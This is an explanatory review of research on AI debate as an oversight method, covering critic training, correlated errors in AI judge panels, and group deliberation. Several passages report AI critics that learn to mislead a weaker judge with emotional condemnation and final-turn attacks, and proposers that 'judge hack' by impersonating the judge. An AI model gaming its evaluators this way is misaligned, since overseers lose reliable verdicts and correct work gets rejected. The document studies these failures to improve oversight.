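Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that the critic may not need training. It imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with an AI judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting stronger critiques made almost no further difference.

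By contrast, in the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. Sampling may have been too mild a test because it chooses among solutions to one problem at a time, so the proposer cannot learn a trick on one problem and use it on the next. A proposer in training can do this, and a fixed critic might not keep up. The sampling experiment was also small, with 28 problems in its main analysis.

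### More accurate answers and a misled AI judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems, with a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, ending between the levels reached by training without a critic and training on true answers. Meanwhile, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, the critic first said that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

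Both results are possible because training the proposer requires only that correct solutions receive more reward than wrong ones, not that the AI judge be accurate. In an invented example, 60% of the proposer's solutions are correct.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | AI judge's accuracy | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 80% | 50% | 68% | 0.30 |
| Late in training | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.15 |

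By the end, the AI judge is right only half the time and rejects most correct solutions. But a correct solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward, so training continues to favour correct solutions, though less strongly. If the critic could make the AI judge reject everything, $J$ would be zero and the proposer would stop learning from the verdicts.

Tricks by the proposer are more damaging. If impersonating the AI judge gets wrong solutions accepted as often as correct ones, $J$ is also zero. If a wrong solution with the trick does better than a correct one without it, training favours the trick and accuracy can fall, as it did in the baseline of Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study.

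The gain Wells and colleagues found may partly reflect their setup. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues probably limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Some of the gain could come from the model learning to work within that limit, and accuracy rose even without a critic. The published comparison also comes from only one training run per method.

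A developer who only wants better solutions might tolerate a misleading critic and discard it after training. But anyone who relied on the AI judge's verdicts would be worse off, because the judge would reject correct work. Wells and colleagues suggested penalising critics when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They did not establish whether such changes would solve the problem or only lead the critic to use subtler tricks.

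## Do panels of judges resist persuasion better than one judge?

In those training runs, the critic learned the habits of a single AI judge. A panel would be harder to exploit if a trick that fools one member usually fails on the others. But if the same trick works on most members, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single judge.

### The Condorcet calculation

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the accuracy of the voters. Suppose each of three judges picks the correct side with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

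$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1 - p)$$

If each judge is right 60% of the time, the formula gives $0.216 + 0.432$, so a panel of three is right 64.8% of the time. A panel of seven is right 71.0% of the time. But if judges are usually wrong, a panel does worse than a single judge. When each judge is right 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35.2% of the time and a panel of seven 29.0%.

A judge's average accuracy can hide a mixture of the two cases. In an invented example, half the debates are ordinary, and judges are right 80% of the time. In the other half, the dishonest side's argument is so persuasive that only 40% of judges see through it. A single judge is therefore right 60% of the time overall.

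| Number of judges | Right 60% of the time in every debate | Ordinary debates | Debates with the persuasive argument | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 71% | 97% | 29% | 63% |
| 101 | 98% | 100% | 2% | 51% |

A very large panel judges almost every ordinary debate correctly but misjudges almost every debate that would fool most individual judges, so it ends up less accurate than one judge. Its members tend to make the same errors, so a debate that fools one will probably fool the next. Training could make this worse, because judge hacking is rewarded most when one argument works on most of the panel.

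The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, which surveys Condorcet's result and its successors, discusses voters who share evidence. Judges of a debate share nearly all their evidence because they read the same transcript. When judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues reached the wrong verdict after a debate between humans, the honest debater had often left out important evidence. Additional judges reading the same transcript would have lacked that evidence too.

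Members of a panel can also copy one another. Suppose each member of a large panel would be right with probability $p$ alone, but adopts the view of one articulate colleague with probability $f$. When that colleague is wrong, the others are right with probability $(1 - f)p$. The majority can be expected to overcome the colleague's mistake only if this is more than one half, which means

$$f < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

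Judges who are right 60% of the time can defer to one colleague in up to one case in six before the panel becomes unreliable, and judges who are right 80% of the time can do so in up to three in eight. Moderated citizen groups showed little consistent domination, but even a little deference could make a panel of weak judges go wrong.

### How independent AI judges are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured correlated errors among nine AI judges from seven model families. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

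$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of AI judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of AI judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6.

The panel of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas the simulation predicted fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

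When the AI judges chose the better of two answers, a task closer to preference labelling, the panel was again worth about two votes. It scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%. On the sentence task, asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Comparing a panel with its best member is a strict test, because a developer may not know in advance which member that is. The nine AI judges averaged about 67.5% on the sentence task, so the panel beat the average member by more than four points. That gain is useful but far smaller than it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

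People looked more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. But this comparison favours people because the study defined the most common human answer as correct, so it could not count a mistake that most people made. A persuasive argument might cause that kind of mistake. Nobody was trying to mislead the human annotators either, so the estimate is weak evidence of how independent judges would remain in a debate.

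Asking one model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that errors in repeated votes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest model was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

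### Combining people's votes

Panels of people might do better. Carro and colleagues (2026) tested this by reanalysing the answers of 216 people from three of their debate experiments. They formed 72 artificial groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. They then combined each group's answers by simple majority or by a vote that gave more weight to people who were more confident after the debate.

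| | Group accuracy before the debate | Group accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Weighted, where most members began with the correct general belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Weighted, where most members began with the wrong general belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |

The overall gains were statistically significant under both voting rules ($p = 0.028$), but they combine the effects of debate and voting. Across the three experiments, 48.5% of the 324 participants were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. The simple majority's accuracy was only about four percentage points above the average participant's after the debate, and the weighted vote's was about seven points above. This comparison is rough because the groups included only 216 of those participants and the margin of error for 72 groups is about 11 points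 either way.

The two voting rules differed by only two groups out of 72, so the experiment doesn't show that weighting by confidence is better. There was some reason to use it, since across two of the experiments verdicts were right 61% of the time overall but 74% of the time when the judge was at least 75% confident. In the detective debates, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A debater who could make judges wrongly confident would win their votes and also make those votes count for more.

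The bottom row of the table shows that groups in which most members started with the wrong general belief still chose the wrong answer more often than not, even though debate had helped them a great deal. Voting cannot remove a misconception that most of the panel still shares. Choosing judges with different backgrounds might reduce that risk, although an organiser who doesn't know the answer can't select people with the correct belief.

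### Discussion after the debate

Carro and colleagues also had 127 people discuss the debate after giving their own verdicts. They met in small text chats and did not have to reach agreement. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and ended the session after three to ten minutes. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, because six people switched to the correct answer and seven switched to the wrong one. Average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

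In another experiment, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that defended opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance, and confidence rose by five points. Like consultancy, discussion risked making people more confident without making them clearly more accurate.

With AI judges, the researchers could control which belief the majority held. They instructed some judges to hold a correct general belief and others a wrong one, then formed panels of three or seven in which one belief had one more supporter than the other. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models and assigned the judges different demographic identities. The judges read a debate, gave their answers and then discussed them for three rounds.

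In uniform panels of three, AI judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, minority judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%. The next table divides minority judges by the belief they had been assigned.

| Panel | Minority members with the correct belief who gave up the right answer | Minority members with the wrong belief who adopted the right answer |
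|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, the minority adopted the majority's position more often when the minority was right, though the difference was not statistically significant in panels of three. Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong position may have been more persuasive, or that models instructed to hold a wrong belief may have held it more firmly. In diverse panels, the minority switched more often when it was wrong, but this difference was significant only in panels of seven. The evidence that judges conform is much stronger than the evidence that errors are more persuasive than the truth.

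Discussion raised accuracy in diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in uniform panels of seven fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The experiment did not separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of assigning identities. Kohli found that the three pairs of AI judges with the most similar errors each paired judges from different companies, which is a reason not to credit the mixture of models alone.

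Requiring agreement reduced the accuracy of uniform three-judge panels from 49.0% to 44.0%, a net loss of 19 correct verdicts across 386 panels. Persuasion may not explain the entire drop, because about 16 panels failed to agree and the researchers counted those as wrong. The researchers call all their panel results preliminary and did not test voting in diverse panels.

Other studies of AI judges also differ on whether discussion helps. In *SLMJury* (2026), groups of small models that debated were 0.7 to 3.3 points less accurate than their strongest member, while the best panel of three that voted without debating beat the best single AI judge by 0.06 points. But in *Reasoning Jury* (2026), where AI judges looked for errors in a model's reasoning, moderated discussion did better than majority voting. Voting found only 38% to 63% of the errors, although the errors it reported were more likely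 to be real than those reported by the other methods.

The task may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose three reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding a subtle flaw. At least one will find it 66% of the time, but two or more will do so only 22% of the time, so a majority vote will usually overrule a reviewer who finds it. Discussion lets that reviewer show the flaw to the others. This helps only if they can check the claim, because otherwise a confident but mistaken reviewer could persuade them in the same way.

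### Why discussion improved numerical estimates

The best-known evidence in favour of group discussion comes from a live event in Buenos Aires. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people for numerical estimates, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on each of four answers. Afterwards, they gave revised estimates on their own.

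The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial estimates. Discussion seems to have caused the improvement, because people's second estimates barely improved on questions they had not discussed. But the benefit depended on combining several groups that had talked separately, since the answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of their own members' initial estimates.

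Discussion made opinions within each group more alike but pushed the groups further apart. If one group settles on 280 metres and another on 350, their average can be closer to the truth than either estimate. But a vote for the guilty suspect and a vote for the innocent one can't be averaged into a better verdict.

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, illustrate the difference with a team deciding whether to build software or buy it for $100,000, when building would cost less. After the team talks, its average estimate of the building cost falls from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth. Yet the share voting to buy rises from 60% to 80%, because some members who had correctly estimated a cost below $100,000 move towards the group average and raise their estimates above that price.

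In one experiment, people in groups of 20 answered either/or questions, saw how the others had voted, and answered again. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points in the 26 groups that began with a wrong majority, while it rose by 9.3 points in the 33 that began with a correct one. In one group, support for the wrong answer rose from 53% to 74%. People who were wrong changed their minds more often than people who were right (21% against 13%), but not often enough to prevent the average decline in groups that began with a wrong majority.

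Those participants saw only votes, whereas the people in Carro and colleagues' chats could exchange reasons, so the experiments are not directly comparable. Also, nobody was trying to mislead the participants in Buenos Aires, and each group produced its own arguments, while judges who discuss a debate all start from the same two cases. If a persuasive speech pushes every group in the same direction, averaging the groups' answers will preserve the error.

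Organisers could still use part of the method by collecting private verdicts first, having several small groups discuss the debate separately, and then averaging the probabilities they assign to each side. However, confident speakers also had some sway over discussion in Buenos Aires. In a follow-up, 100 students rated how well different statements described the way they had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" averaged 7.7 out of 10, but following whoever sounded most confident also scored between 6.0 and 6.9.

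### Checklists, rubrics and attention to evidence

Panel members will make fewer shared mistakes if each judges better. Scoring rubrics are meant to achieve this by having evaluators rate accuracy, clarity and other qualities separately. Separate scores are not enough for AI outputs, because in Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' general impressions still affected how many factual errors they reported. A rubric would probably help more if evaluators had to look something up to complete it, such as the sentence in a source that supports each claim.

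Checklists have a similar limitation. They help only if an item exposes the kind of error that is present and the evaluator applies that item correctly. The research questions that Recchia and colleagues gave people did not improve accuracy, although a better list might have.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two risks when a person checks a model's claims. The check may miss a false claim even when done properly, and the person may do it wrong. As an invented example, suppose a properly done check misses a false claim 20% of the time, and the person does the check wrong 10% of the time, which always lets the claim through. One check then misses a false claim 28% of the time, and three independent checks all miss it about 2% of the time. But if all three depend on the same misunderstanding, the figure could stay at 28%. A long checklist can therefore have the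 same weakness as a large panel, because shared errors can remove the benefit of adding more checks or judges. Each added check also creates another chance to reject a correct answer by mistake.

Directing judges' attention to evidence looks more promising, but the support for it is indirect. Khan and colleagues told all their judges to trust only verified quotations, so their experiment can't show how much that instruction helped. In the detective debates, relying on physical evidence was associated with much higher accuracy in only one story, and nobody had assigned judges to look for it.

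In court, judges instruct jurors and often divide a charge into elements that the prosecution must prove one by one. A debate organiser could similarly ask evaluators which facts each side needs, what evidence supports them and whether the opponent has answered it. This might stop a fluent summary from hiding a missing step. None of the debate experiments with human judges compared people with and without such a checklist, so whether it would help them judge AI outputs is still a guess.

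Procedures that work in court also won't necessarily work for AI debate. Jurors hear witnesses cross-examined and follow rules about what evidence they may consider, while the judge of an AI debate may have only the debaters' text. Many juries must discuss the case and reach agreement, but discussion did not make people more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiment, and requiring their AI judges to agree made those judges worse.

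Researchers could test a checklist by giving it to half the judges in an experiment like Liu and colleagues'. A good checklist should both make verdicts more accurate and reduce the shift towards the side using rhetoric.
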